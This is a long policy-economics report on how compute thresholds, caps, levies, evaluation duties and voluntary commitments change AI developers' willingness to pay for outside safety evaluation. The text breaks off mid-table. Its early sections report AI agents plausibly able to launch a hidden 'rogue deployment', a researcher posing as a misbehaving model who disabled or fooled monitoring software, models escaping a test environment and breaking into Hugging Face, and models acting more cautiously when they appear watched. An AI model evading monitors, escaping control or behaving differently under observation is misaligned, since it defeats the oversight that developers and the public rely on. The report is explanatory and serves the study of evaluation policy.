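# How compute policy changes AI developers' demand for external safety evaluation

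## What do AI developers buy from outside evaluators, and which compute policies are in question?

External evaluation is the testing of an AI model by an organisation that the model's developer does not control. It may test the model's dangerous capabilities (whether it can help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network), its behaviour, or its safeguards. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their own models, and in recent years they have also let outsiders test them, mostly by choice. Governments have begun to regulate AI partly through compute, the computing work used to train or run a model. Compute is commonly measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) or chip-hours (one processor running for one hour).

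A compute policy can raise or lower a developer's willingness to pay for an outside evaluation, and it can change the kind of evaluation the developer wants. Willingness to pay is the highest fee at which the developer would still rather have the evaluation than go without it. A developer might pay a high fee for a test that finds nothing, so rigour also matters, meaning how likely an evaluation is to find a serious fault if there is one. No known study measures developers' willingness to pay directly, so any conclusion about it has to rest on developers' past behaviour, formal models, and inference from other industries.

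### Three kinds of outside check

People use "evaluation" and "audit" loosely, and the words cover services that differ a good deal in what they need from the developer.

External evaluators need access to the model. A large recent example is a study by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says its staff had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information on how those companies use the models internally. The staff ran six benchmarks (standard sets of scored tasks), set eight open-ended challenges, and reviewed incidents that the companies had privately reported to them. They concluded that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step direction, plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment",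 a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. One METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. Monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had covered the researcher's notes. METR wrote this account for its donors, which is a reason to be somewhat skeptical of its claim that no independent assessment had been more rigorous, but the study still shows how much access developers have been willing to grant.

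A process audit is an outside check that a developer follows its own safety rules or the law, and the auditor doesn't need access to a model. Illinois will require process audits from January 2028, when developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must start commissioning independent compliance audits and publishing summaries, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Auditors rely on governance records, incident reports and, above all, access to staff. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, says a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, because auditors "need access to people, primarily".

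A compute audit checks how much computing a developer used and for what, which doesn't require questioning the model. One proposed example comes from *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which names a training compute figure as the sort of claim an outsider could verify and lists compute allocation among the confidential information that auditors should receive. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for 90 days, the run comes to about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An auditor would want usage logs, chip inventories and cloud bills to confirm those three inputs, plus some way to tell training from other work on the same machines.

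Brundage and colleagues would combine all of these services into one, which they call "frontier AI auditing". It includes evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or company, and verification, which confirms whether a particular claim is true, and it covers the whole company instead of one model at a time. They grade such audits on four assurance levels, according to how much the auditor takes on trust. The lowest level corresponds to the best current practice, and they consider the top two not yet feasible. For analyzing the effect of compute policy, though, it is better to consider the services separately, because a policy can raise demand for one and not another. A government that taxes chip-hours needs an accurate count of them, so developers could end up paying for many compute audits without buying any additional model tests.

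Access also determines how useful an evaluation is to anyone other than the developer. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) calls an evaluation independent when the evaluators can use their own judgement over methods and findings and publish without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their computers. It draws on an existing standard, AEF-1, for the minimum conditions: open-ended queries to the model and ideally access to its internal workings, enough compute to repeat and vary the tests, enough time, and freedom over scope, methods and the presentation of results. Evaluators also have to keep their questions secret from the developer, which could otherwise train its model to answer them. MINT describes a pilot with AVERI, an auditing institute that Miles Brundage has led since it launched in January 2026. Google opened its systems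 to AVERI but could not see the test prompts.

Even when evaluators have generous access to a model, their results are uncertain. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of human control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make results informative outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, says in the same piece that each step from a single model to a larger system, and then to several interacting agents, adds more sources of variation. Models may also behave differently depending on who appears to be testing them. Krywko reports an experiment at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, in which researchers kept the tasks the same but varied the identity they presented to the model. The effects were small on average, but the models answered more cautiously and reasoned at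 greater length when the researchers appeared to be employees of AI labs.

### Who does the testing, and who pays for it

Most specialist evaluators are small non-profits that rely on donations. The best known is METR, which Beth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, founded in 2022 (Business Standard, *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*). It had 20 employees in March 2024 (TIME, *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*) and still had fewer than 50 full-time staff by October 2026. Its funding has grown much faster. In August, METR announced commitments of around $71 million over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024 (CNBC, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026).

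The comparison overstates the growth somewhat, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. For example, in October 2024 *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million for METR's part in a $38 million project with the research institute RAND. That award was larger than the total METR reported receiving that year.

METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. Its donors are foundations, individuals, pooled funds and Britain's AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a technical contract with the European AI Office. When OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to help reconstruct the incident. METR told CNBC it took no payment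 for the review. The same funding policy covers routine work such as the evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, which METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists as partnerships with the developers.

"Buy" is a loose term here, because METR charges no fee. We therefore can't infer from its price the most that OpenAI or Anthropic would have paid. The developers do give up staff time, confidential information, control over an unwelcome finding, and free use of their models, which METR acknowledges is "significant". Free use also makes METR dependent on the developers. Adan and colleagues count credits from a provider as only partial control over an evaluator's resources, because the provider can take them away.

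Other non-profits follow a similar pattern. Epoch AI tracks AI progress and builds benchmarks. Its *Funders* page lists $22.7 million in general support from the foundation Coefficient Giving in October 2026, up from $8.5 million in April 2025. Transluce and Apollo Research also do outside testing, and CNBC counts both among the "small third-party groups" that the large developers now rely on.

Commercial evaluators do charge for their work. Vals AI grew from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, but its business is benchmarking how well models perform industry-specific tasks. The funding suggests that investors expect demand for measurement of AI, but it is weak evidence that developers want anyone to look for dangers. In early 2025, Scale AI, a data and testing company, agreed with the US government's AI institute that developers of any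 size could test their models with Scale. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* mentions that developers could choose whether to share the results with the government, which would likely appeal to a buyer worried about a bad result. The clearest case of a developer paying for safety work is Anthropic, which is funding the contribution of Faculty, a specialist AI business within the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation" and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

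Government institutes test models at public expense. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both examine models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. But in April 2026 the UK institute could not verify the final configuration of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out, and no rule obliged OpenAI to act on the institute's advice. Institutes from ten countries have run three published joint exercises, but not all of them can test a frontier model alone. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute contributed tasks, translation and analysis to the exercise on agents, but there is no record of it running a model.

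All of these bodies are tiny compared with the developers, which CNBC reports have raised tens of billions of dollars and employ thousands of people; $71 million is less than one per cent of even $10 billion. Money may no longer be the tightest constraint, at least for METR, which Barnes has said struggles to hire enough researchers despite its new funds. If that is true across the field, a sudden rise in demand would lengthen queues and raise fees well before it produced many more good tests.

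Some inputs to an evaluation are expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one evaluator said that a responsible test of hacking ability would require him to buy information about undisclosed software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. A frontier developer dismissed the concern and suggested that its model could search the open internet for flaws instead. These sums are costs of materials and, like the donations and funding rounds, are a poor guide to the fee for a complete evaluation.

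Evaluators are small sellers with a few large buyers, so they have reason to avoid offending them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who wrote two laws on AI auditors, says in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators tell her they have to be careful because they want the companies to let them back in. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) attributes the problem to fees and to dependence on repeat contracts from one company. Bauer-Kahan's remark suggests that refusing fees would only partly solve it, since an evaluator that takes no money still needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

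### Why regulators reach for compute

Compute is a practical measure for a government deciding which developers to watch. Data centres log the use of their chips, and cloud companies bill for it. Because compute is expensive, a high enough threshold covers only a handful of well-funded companies and leaves out universities and small firms. A few companies design and manufacture the leading chips, and a small number of cloud providers own much of the hardware, so a regulator has few companies to deal with. Adan and colleagues cite a body of research that treats control over compute as a way to govern AI for these reasons. A developer can also estimate the compute for a training run before it begins, whereas the model's capabilities become clear only once the model can be tested.

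Compute is a crude measure of risk. Brundage and colleagues instead define a system as frontier AI if its performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of capability benchmarks, because they think capabilities bear more directly on risk than computing power or research spending. Their threshold rises as the best systems improve. If a threshold is a fixed number of FLOP, a dangerous model can eventually fall below it, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

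Much of the risk also arises after the main training run. Further training and tools such as a web browser or a code editor can extend what a model does, sometimes with little extra compute. Conrad Stosz, head of governance at Transluce, told NPR that the risk also depends on what a model is used for and who can access it. Suppose two developers each spend 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. One keeps its model behind tested safeguards and monitors its own agents, and the other does neither. A compute audit would produce the same figure for both, and only an evaluation could reveal the difference in safeguards and monitoring.

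### Four instruments and their economics

This report covers four kinds of policy. An evaluation duty legally requires a developer to test its models or have outsiders test them. The duty often applies once training passes a compute threshold, which is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply (10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act). A compute cap limits the compute for a training run, a company, a type of work or a whole industry. A government may administer a cap through compute permits, which are rights to use a stated amount of compute and may be tradable. A compute levy is a tax or fee on each unit of compute. A voluntary commitment, such as the White House accord of September 2026, is a developer's own promise, which the law does not enforce.

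The usual economic case for intervention is the externality, a harm that falls on people other than those who cause it. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI ran the test but another company suffered the break-in. Externalities reduce developers' demand for evaluation. If a fault has a one per cent chance of causing $10 billion of damage, and the developer would bear a tenth of that damage, finding and fixing the fault is worth $100 million to society on average but only $10 million to the developer. A self-interested developer would therefore turn down a $30 million evaluation even though the public would benefit from it. Liability law, a levy or a legal duty can each narrow that gap in different ways.

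Caps bring in a further idea, the shadow price, which is what one more unit of something would be worth to a person who has reached a limit on it. Let *V*(*c*) be the value that a developer gets from *c* units of compute, and *p* the market price of a unit. Without a cap the developer keeps buying until the last unit is worth just what it costs, *V*′(*c*) = *p*. Under a binding cap *C* it has to stop earlier, and the shadow price is the gain it misses on the next unit:

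λ = *V*′(*C*) − *p*

With invented numbers, suppose a chip-hour costs $2 and an extra one is worth 10 − 0.05*c* dollars to the developer, where *c* is its total use in millions of chip-hours. The developer would choose 160 million. Under a cap of 100 million, another chip-hour would be worth $5, so the shadow price is $3. A levy of $3 per chip-hour would also reduce its use to 100 million, but the developer would owe $300 million, while it would owe nothing under a cap with free permits.

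In this form, neither policy takes safety test results into account. The answer is the same for a careful developer and a reckless one with the same *V*. A cap or levy becomes evaluation-linked when its burden depends on an evaluation result. One way to do this is with a risk multiplier, which raises or lowers the permits or levy a developer owes per unit of compute. If a good result carried a multiplier of 0.8, the developer in the example would save $60 million on the same 100 million chip-hours. That saving is a strong reason to pay for an evaluation and an equally strong reason to prefer an evaluator who is likely to return a good result.

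## When is an outside evaluation worth its cost to a developer?

A developer that arranges an outside evaluation today usually gets no tax cut or extra compute permits in return. It must expect to gain in some other way, and it also bears costs that never appear on an evaluator's invoice. A simple sum puts the gains and costs together:

*W* = *D* + *S* + *A* + *O* − *C*

*W* is the most the developer would pay for the evaluation. *D* is the private loss it avoids by finding faults before they do damage. *S* is the gain in trust from customers, insurers, investors and courts. *A* is the value of any legal permission that depends on the evaluation, such as the right to release a model. *O* is any reduction in a compute bill, such as the $60 million saving from a good risk multiplier. *C* is what the evaluation costs the developer apart from the fee, including delay, staff time, compute, leaks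 and the chance of an embarrassing finding. If *W* is negative, the developer would turn down even a free evaluation.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the terms interact. Suppose a developer has spent $500 million on a training run, and the model has a 2% chance of having a serious fault. An outside evaluation has a 50% chance of finding the fault, which the developer could then fix cheaply. A missed fault would cost the developer $400 million in compensation and lost sales. *D* is therefore 0.02 × 0.5 × $400 million, or $4 million. If *S* is $1 million, *C* is $3.5 million, and no law or compute policy rewards the test, then *W* is $1.5 million, or 0.3% of the cost of the run.

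Because *W* is a small difference between larger numbers, it can easily turn negative. At a 10% annual cost of capital, each week of delay in releasing a $500 million model costs about $1 million, so the delay from a two-week test would account for more than half of *C*. Another two weeks would bring *W* to about −$0.4 million. These figures leave out sales lost to competitors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals. Friedman, in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company cuts corners even if all would prefer to put safety first. A rule that delayed every developer equally would prevent much of this loss of sales, which an evaluator can't do by working faster for one client.

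### Private and social value

The externality is large in this example. If the fault would cost society $4 billion in total, finding it is worth $40 million to society but only $4 million to the developer. Even $40 million may understate the value of the evaluation. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points out that when a company that deploys AI checks its systems, it also produces precedents, tools and safety knowledge that other companies can use.

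The developer also counts some losses that are not losses to society as a whole. If customers move to an equally careful rival during the delay, the rival gains roughly what the developer loses. An embarrassing finding hurts the developer but may be something the public needs to know.

The size of the gap depends partly on how a developer makes money. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a developer may gain by releasing a model openly, for example if it becomes a technical standard, while strangers bear the harm from misuse. A company that sells access to a hosted model may instead be biased toward restriction, which protects its subscription revenue and its hold on users. Such a company might even benefit from an alarming evaluation that justified keeping the model closed.

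*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a closely related decision, whether to try an AI product on a limited group of users before releasing it to everyone. A trial may reveal how harmful the product is, and the developer can then withdraw it. The developer skips the trial if the price of a licence exceeds the harm it expects to suffer itself from one more user. Suppose a licence sells for $10 and each user causes a tenth of a cent of harm to each of 100,000 households. The total harm is $100 per user, so a planner who cared about everyone would run a trial first. A developer that suffers only one household's harm compares $10 with a tenth of a cent and releases the product to everyone. A developer that suffers no harm never runs a trial of a product that people will pay for.

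An outside evaluation is expensive and the developer can often keep the findings private, whereas a limited release in Guerreiro and colleagues' model has no fixed cost and everyone sees the result. Still, developers in the model sometimes choose to test without being told to. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's April 2026 release of its Claude Mythos model to a restricted group, as the kind of trial they predict. A single case is not enough to establish whether Anthropic's own exposure to harm was the reason for the trial.

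Developers' publications provide older evidence of their priorities. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) classified 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI released between January 2022 and July 2024. Nine (11%) were about safety evaluations, compared with 31 (39%) about making better use of human feedback in training. Delaney and colleagues name reputation, regulation and usefulness as the main corporate incentives for safety research. Human feedback also makes a chatbot more useful to customers, while evaluations rarely improve the product so directly. However, a count of papers is a weak guide to spending, and companies have reasons to leave some safety research unpublished.

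### How much of customers' trust reaches the developer

Customers can pay for safety indirectly, through the price of the model. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, value an AI investment as its expected return minus a penalty for risk:

value = *E*(*X*) − *λσ*(*X*)

*E*(*X*) is the average return, *σ*(*X*) is the standard deviation, which measures how widely returns vary, and *λ* is how strongly the buyer dislikes that variation. Suppose a bank expects an average return of $10 million from an AI system, with a standard deviation of $4 million, and the bank's *λ* is 1. The system is worth $10 million − (1 × $4 million) = $6 million to the bank. An evaluation that reduced the standard deviation to $3 million would raise that value to $7 million.

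The developer wouldn't collect all of the extra $1 million. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms. The firms bear the cost when the AI model misbehaves. The provider bears none of it directly, but it can negotiate higher fees for a safer model. Bargaining gives the provider only part of the benefit, so it may invest less in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more safety, but they don't because each bargains separately. With subscription fees and equal bargaining power, the provider in Tsoy's model gets half of the gain from extra safety. On that basis, two customers like the bank would supply the whole $1 million of *S* in the base case.

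Tsoy studies spending on safety rather than on tests and leaves out catastrophic risks. For those risks, *S* is probably a poor substitute for *D*, because a bank has little reason to pay to protect people who are not its customers. Some developers would get very little *S* of any kind. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence Inc., which does not prioritize selling to businesses.

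### Why not test in-house?

A developer can use its own staff to find faults. They know the model, can start before training ends, and can fix a problem without anyone outside the company hearing about it. Suppose an in-house test would find 40% of serious faults at a total cost of $1 million. It would save $3.2 million in expected losses, for a net gain of $2.2 million. That is more than the $1.5 million gain from the outside evaluation, even before subtracting the evaluator's fee.

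The in-house test also makes the outside one less valuable, because it lowers the chance of a remaining fault from 2% to 1.2%. If the outside evaluation finds half of what remains, *D* falls to $2.4 million and *W* to −$0.1 million, so the developer would refuse the evaluation even for free. Large developers test their models in-house and still let METR and other outside evaluators test them, so they must expect larger gains or lower costs than in this example. However, accepting a free test shows only that *W* is not negative.

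An outside evaluator is most useful when it looks for faults that the developer's staff would miss. Brundage and colleagues argue that close-knit teams are prone to groupthink, and that companies may press safety staff to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning, because Boeing carried out much of the plane's certification itself. The argument is a good one from the public's point of view, but it is less persuasive as a prediction of what developers will buy, because a manager who hurries the in-house team is unlikely to seek a stricter team outside.

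Trust is harder to produce in-house, because customers and courts know that the company wants to pass its own test and so have reason to discount the result. A developer with a strong internal team may therefore want an outside evaluation mainly for the trust it brings (*S*). In that case, the evaluator's reputation matters more to the developer than any faults the evaluation might find.

### Judging an evaluation's quality

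Rigour has diminishing returns for the buyer. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model the chance that a set of tests reveals how dangerous an AI system is. If the system has passed a danger threshold by a distance *x*, and the tests have a constant sensitivity *r* over that range, they fail to reveal the crossing with probability e^(−*rx*). Tests with a 50% chance of success would therefore reach 75% if their sensitivity doubled and 87.5% if it tripled. Applying the same pattern to the fault in the base case gives these values:

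| Sensitivity of the tests | Chance of finding the fault | *D* | Value to society | Clean results per 10,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a sham) | 0% | $0 | $0 | 10,000 |
| Base case | 50% | $4m | $40m | 9,900 |
| Doubled | 75% | $6m | $60m | 9,850 |
| Tripled | 87.5% | $7m | $70m | 9,825 |

A developer would pay at most $2 million to double the test's sensitivity, although society would gain $20 million. Customers also learn almost nothing about the test's quality from a clean result (last column), because most models have no serious fault.

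Waiting to see an evaluator's record doesn't help much either. Among 100 models, the base-case test would miss about one fault and a sham would miss two. Developers release far too few large models for anyone to detect that difference. A missed fault may never cause a visible accident, and if it does, the evaluator can often say that the developer changed the model after the test. Brundage and colleagues note that such changes can make a correct conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

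An outside evaluation is what economists call a credence good, meaning the buyer can't judge its quality even after using it, as with a car repair that may not have been necessary. As one remedy, Brundage and colleagues propose checking whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. That would expose careless work, but two evaluators using the same weak test could agree every time.

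If customers can't distinguish a sham from a real evaluation, they will trust both equally. Suppose a sham also brings in $1 million of *S* but costs the developer only $0.2 million in staff time, because it involves no delay and hardly any access. Its *W* is $0.8 million. In the base case the real evaluation is still better, at $1.5 million. But for the developer that has already tested in-house, the real evaluation was worth −$0.1 million, so it would choose the sham. Even a careful developer may want an easy outside test if it believes it has already found the important faults.

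Competition can make this worse. Brundage and colleagues warn of adverse selection, in which careful developers pay for safety while careless ones spend less and make the same claims. They also warn that evaluators competing for developers' contracts may rubber-stamp their clients' claims, as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis.

### Liability and insurance

Liability law raises *D* by making the developer pay for harm to others. If courts would make the developer in the example pay $1 billion for a missed fault, *D* would rise from $4 million to $10 million and *W* would rise to $7.5 million. A sham evaluation doesn't protect the developer against liability, because a certificate doesn't prevent the accident. Liability is therefore one of the few sources of demand that reward finding the fault.

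But a company can't pay more than it has, which lawyers call the judgment-proof problem. Friedman points out that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, far more than any AI company could pay. If a developer is worth $2 billion, *D* in the example can't exceed $20 million, however large the disaster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

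The effect of liability also depends on what the developer believes. In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, if the developer and the regulator agree about the odds of harm, a charge equal to the actual harm leads the developer to test as much as society would want. An optimistic developer expects to pay less. If the developer facing a $1 billion loss thinks the chance of a fault is 0.5% instead of 2%, *D* is only $2.5 million and *W* is zero. A higher penalty could correct for the optimism, but the regulator would need to know how optimistic each developer is.

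Friedman proposes shared residual liability as a remedy for the judgment-proof problem. If a frontier company caused a catastrophe it couldn't fully pay for, the other frontier companies would have to cover the rest, in proportion to their own riskiness. Each company would then have a reason to want its rivals tested strictly. Friedman suggests estimating riskiness from inputs like compute and AI revenue. A formula that used only those two would give a developer no discount for a good evaluation, so demand for evaluation would have to come from rivals' pressure.

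Liability also affects *S* and *C*. Brundage and colleagues expect outside audits to help a company show in court that it took reasonable care. But an audit report could help the other side if it described a fault that the company then ignored, so a developer's lawyers might prefer to have no written record of the fault. Contracts can also shift losses onto the developer. Tomei and colleagues report that some AI providers have offered customers unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover their losses, to keep sales up. This raises *D*, but a customer with such a promise has less reason to ask for an evaluation.

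Insurance on its own weakens the developer's incentive to test. Suppose an insurer covers $300 million of the developer's $400 million loss, leaving the developer with $100 million at stake. *D* then falls to $1 million. The insurer expects to pay $6 million on an untested model and $3 million on one where a test has caught half the faults. If it passes the $3 million difference on as a discount, *S* rises by as much as *D* fell and *W* stays at $1.5 million. If it charges everyone the same premium, *W* drops to −$1.5 million.

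Insurers reward precautions in other markets. Tomei and colleagues describe owners of commercial buildings who put on new roofs to get better rates, and insurers that cut premiums for good cybersecurity or refuse companies without it. An insurer loses money if it gives a discount for a worthless test, so it is a more demanding customer than the developer. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers deserves particular attention, though they acknowledge there is little evidence on how well it works.

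The insurance market may not develop far enough to matter for the most serious risks. Some insurers have begun excluding AI-related harms from their policies. Many businesses build on the same few models, so a single fault could cause many claims at once, which is hard for an insurer to cover. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to do more about the ordinary risks of using AI than about the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

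### Rigour or a certificate?

The base case treats *S* as a fixed gain from being tested. In practice a developer may get its rewards only if the result is clean. Let *p* be the chance of a fault, *q* the chance that the evaluation finds it, *L* the private loss from a missed fault, and *R* the total of *S*, *A* and *O* that comes with a clean result. Then

*W* = *R* − *C* + *pq*(*L* − *R*)

Leaving aside the extra cost of a stricter test, the developer wants a higher *q* only if *L* is greater than *R*. If *L* is $400 million, a $60 million compute saving wouldn't make it prefer a weak test. But if a clean result allowed it to sell a product worth $1 billion, it would prefer that the evaluator miss the fault. Letting the developer fix the fault and retake the test would weaken this incentive, because it would then lose only what the delay costs.

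How an evaluation duty, compute cap, compute levy or voluntary commitment affects demand for outside evaluation depends on which part of the developer's cost-benefit calculation the measure changes, and on whether the developer gains from a strict test or only from the certificate.

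## What changes when the law requires an outside evaluation?

In the base case, no law rewarded the evaluation, so *A* was zero and the developer would pay at most $1.5 million. If a law required an evaluation before a model's release, *A* could be as large as the value of the release. Few laws go that far. California and New York require developers to publish their safety practices, Illinois will require a process audit, and only the European Union comes close to requiring outsiders to test the model itself.

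### Which laws require which outside check

| Law | Trigger | Outside check | Who picks and pays | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act with its code of practice | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | External evaluation, for companies that signed the code's safety chapter | Developer picks and would normally pay | Developer must reduce the risk; the European Commission can fine it or restrict the model |
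| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $500m revenue | Yearly process audit from 2028 | Developer | Developer publishes a redacted report; fines of up to $1m, then $3m |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Closely matches Illinois | None | – | – |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, whatever the developer earns. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate such a model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer can use its own staff. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025). Those that sign its safety chapter also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, and to give them adequate access, information and time.

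The code lets a signatory skip external evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe as a suitable earlier model. The second is when it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. The first exemption concentrates demand on models with new dangers, where testing is most useful. The second gives a reluctant developer a reason to offer a low fee or awkward terms and hope that nobody suitable applies.

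The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and have a model withdrawn from the EU market. For a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

Illinois requires an outside audit of the company rather than an evaluation of its models. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the state's law as the first in the US to require yearly third-party compliance audits of large frontier developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the developer hires the auditor, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably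 needs, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

The auditor works mainly from the developer's own "frontier AI framework", a published document on how the developer measures and manages catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess those risks, but the Illinois law sets no minimum amount of external evaluation. A developer that promises external evaluations in its framework must carry them out, because breaking the framework is a violation. The law can therefore create some demand for external evaluation, but the developer decides how much and has a reason to promise little.

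In Illinois, a developer can still launch a model after an unfavorable audit. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than one day's revenue for the smallest company required to have an audit. A fine that small might lead a developer to buy an audit, but it would not make the developer pay much for one. Publicity may matter more, since customers and journalists will be able to read the auditor's account of any serious lapse.

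Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds in California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. Those two laws require only disclosure. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) also contrasts laws that rely on developers' own documents with the Illinois law, which adds independent verification. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that under SB 53, companies are trusted to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. They argue that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

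Disclosure can still raise *S*, the value of trust. Illinois, for example, requires a large developer to summarise how involved outside evaluators were in its risk assessments, so customers will be able to see if there was no outside involvement. But a developer can meet this requirement with a weak test as easily as with a strong one.

### California's rules for evaluators

In September 2026 California enacted two more laws, which apply to the sellers of audits and evaluations but not to the buyers. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) explains that a state agency must act by January 2028 to select and regulate "independent verification organizations", bodies with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI models. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls this a voluntary framework, so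 SB 813 may make good evaluators easier to identify without requiring anyone to hire them.

The second law creates a register of auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 2029 only registered auditors may sell a "covered AI audit", meaning a check of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. This definition mostly covers process audits. It would probably exclude a non-profit's test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon, unless the test was part of such a compliance check. A registered auditor must list the gaps in the access and evidence it received, which would help readers judge a report that finds no problems. The state can remove an auditor from the register for breaking the rules, after giving it a chance to fix the violation.

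Virginia may follow. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that the state has ordered a study of how to license AI auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

### The federal proposals

Several federal proposals would let the government stop a model. The House FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced, would authorize it to halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have also drafted a bill on catastrophic risks.

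Anthropic circulated its own draft in October 2026. The News International reports that under the draft, the Commerce Department would keep a register of independent evaluators, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent threat would have to tell the department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, but only if the threat involved more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No other department could suspend a model. The draft would also override some state laws on outside evaluation, possibly including the Illinois audit duty.

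On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined much stronger legislation. Common Dreams lists independent safety testing with government authority to block unsafe models, safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further, and independent evaluators working inside companies with "employee-like access". Amodei also suggested that developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agreed with many of these ideas but pointed out that Anthropic's October draft, the only bill its lobbyists had promoted, included none of them.

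The two Anthropic proposals would affect demand very differently. Under the October draft, a court could block a model only in extreme cases, so a strict evaluator would pose little risk to an ordinary launch. Under the November outline, a developer might need a good result for every major model. The waiting period could make testing cheaper, because every developer would have to wait anyway. If a similar wait applied to releases, a two-week test could fit inside it. *C* in the base case would then fall by about $1.9 million, and the developer would pay up to $3.4 million without a promise of a certificate.

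### Demand for the certificate and demand for rigour

Suppose the law does make a certificate the condition for a launch worth $200 million. The developer can choose between the evaluation from the base case, which finds half of all serious faults, and a sham that the regulator also accepts. The most it would pay for each is:

| | No duty | Duty, but no risk of losing the launch | Duty, and the strict test adds a 5% risk of losing the launch |
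|---|---|---|---|
| Sham | $0.8m | $200.8m | $200.8m |
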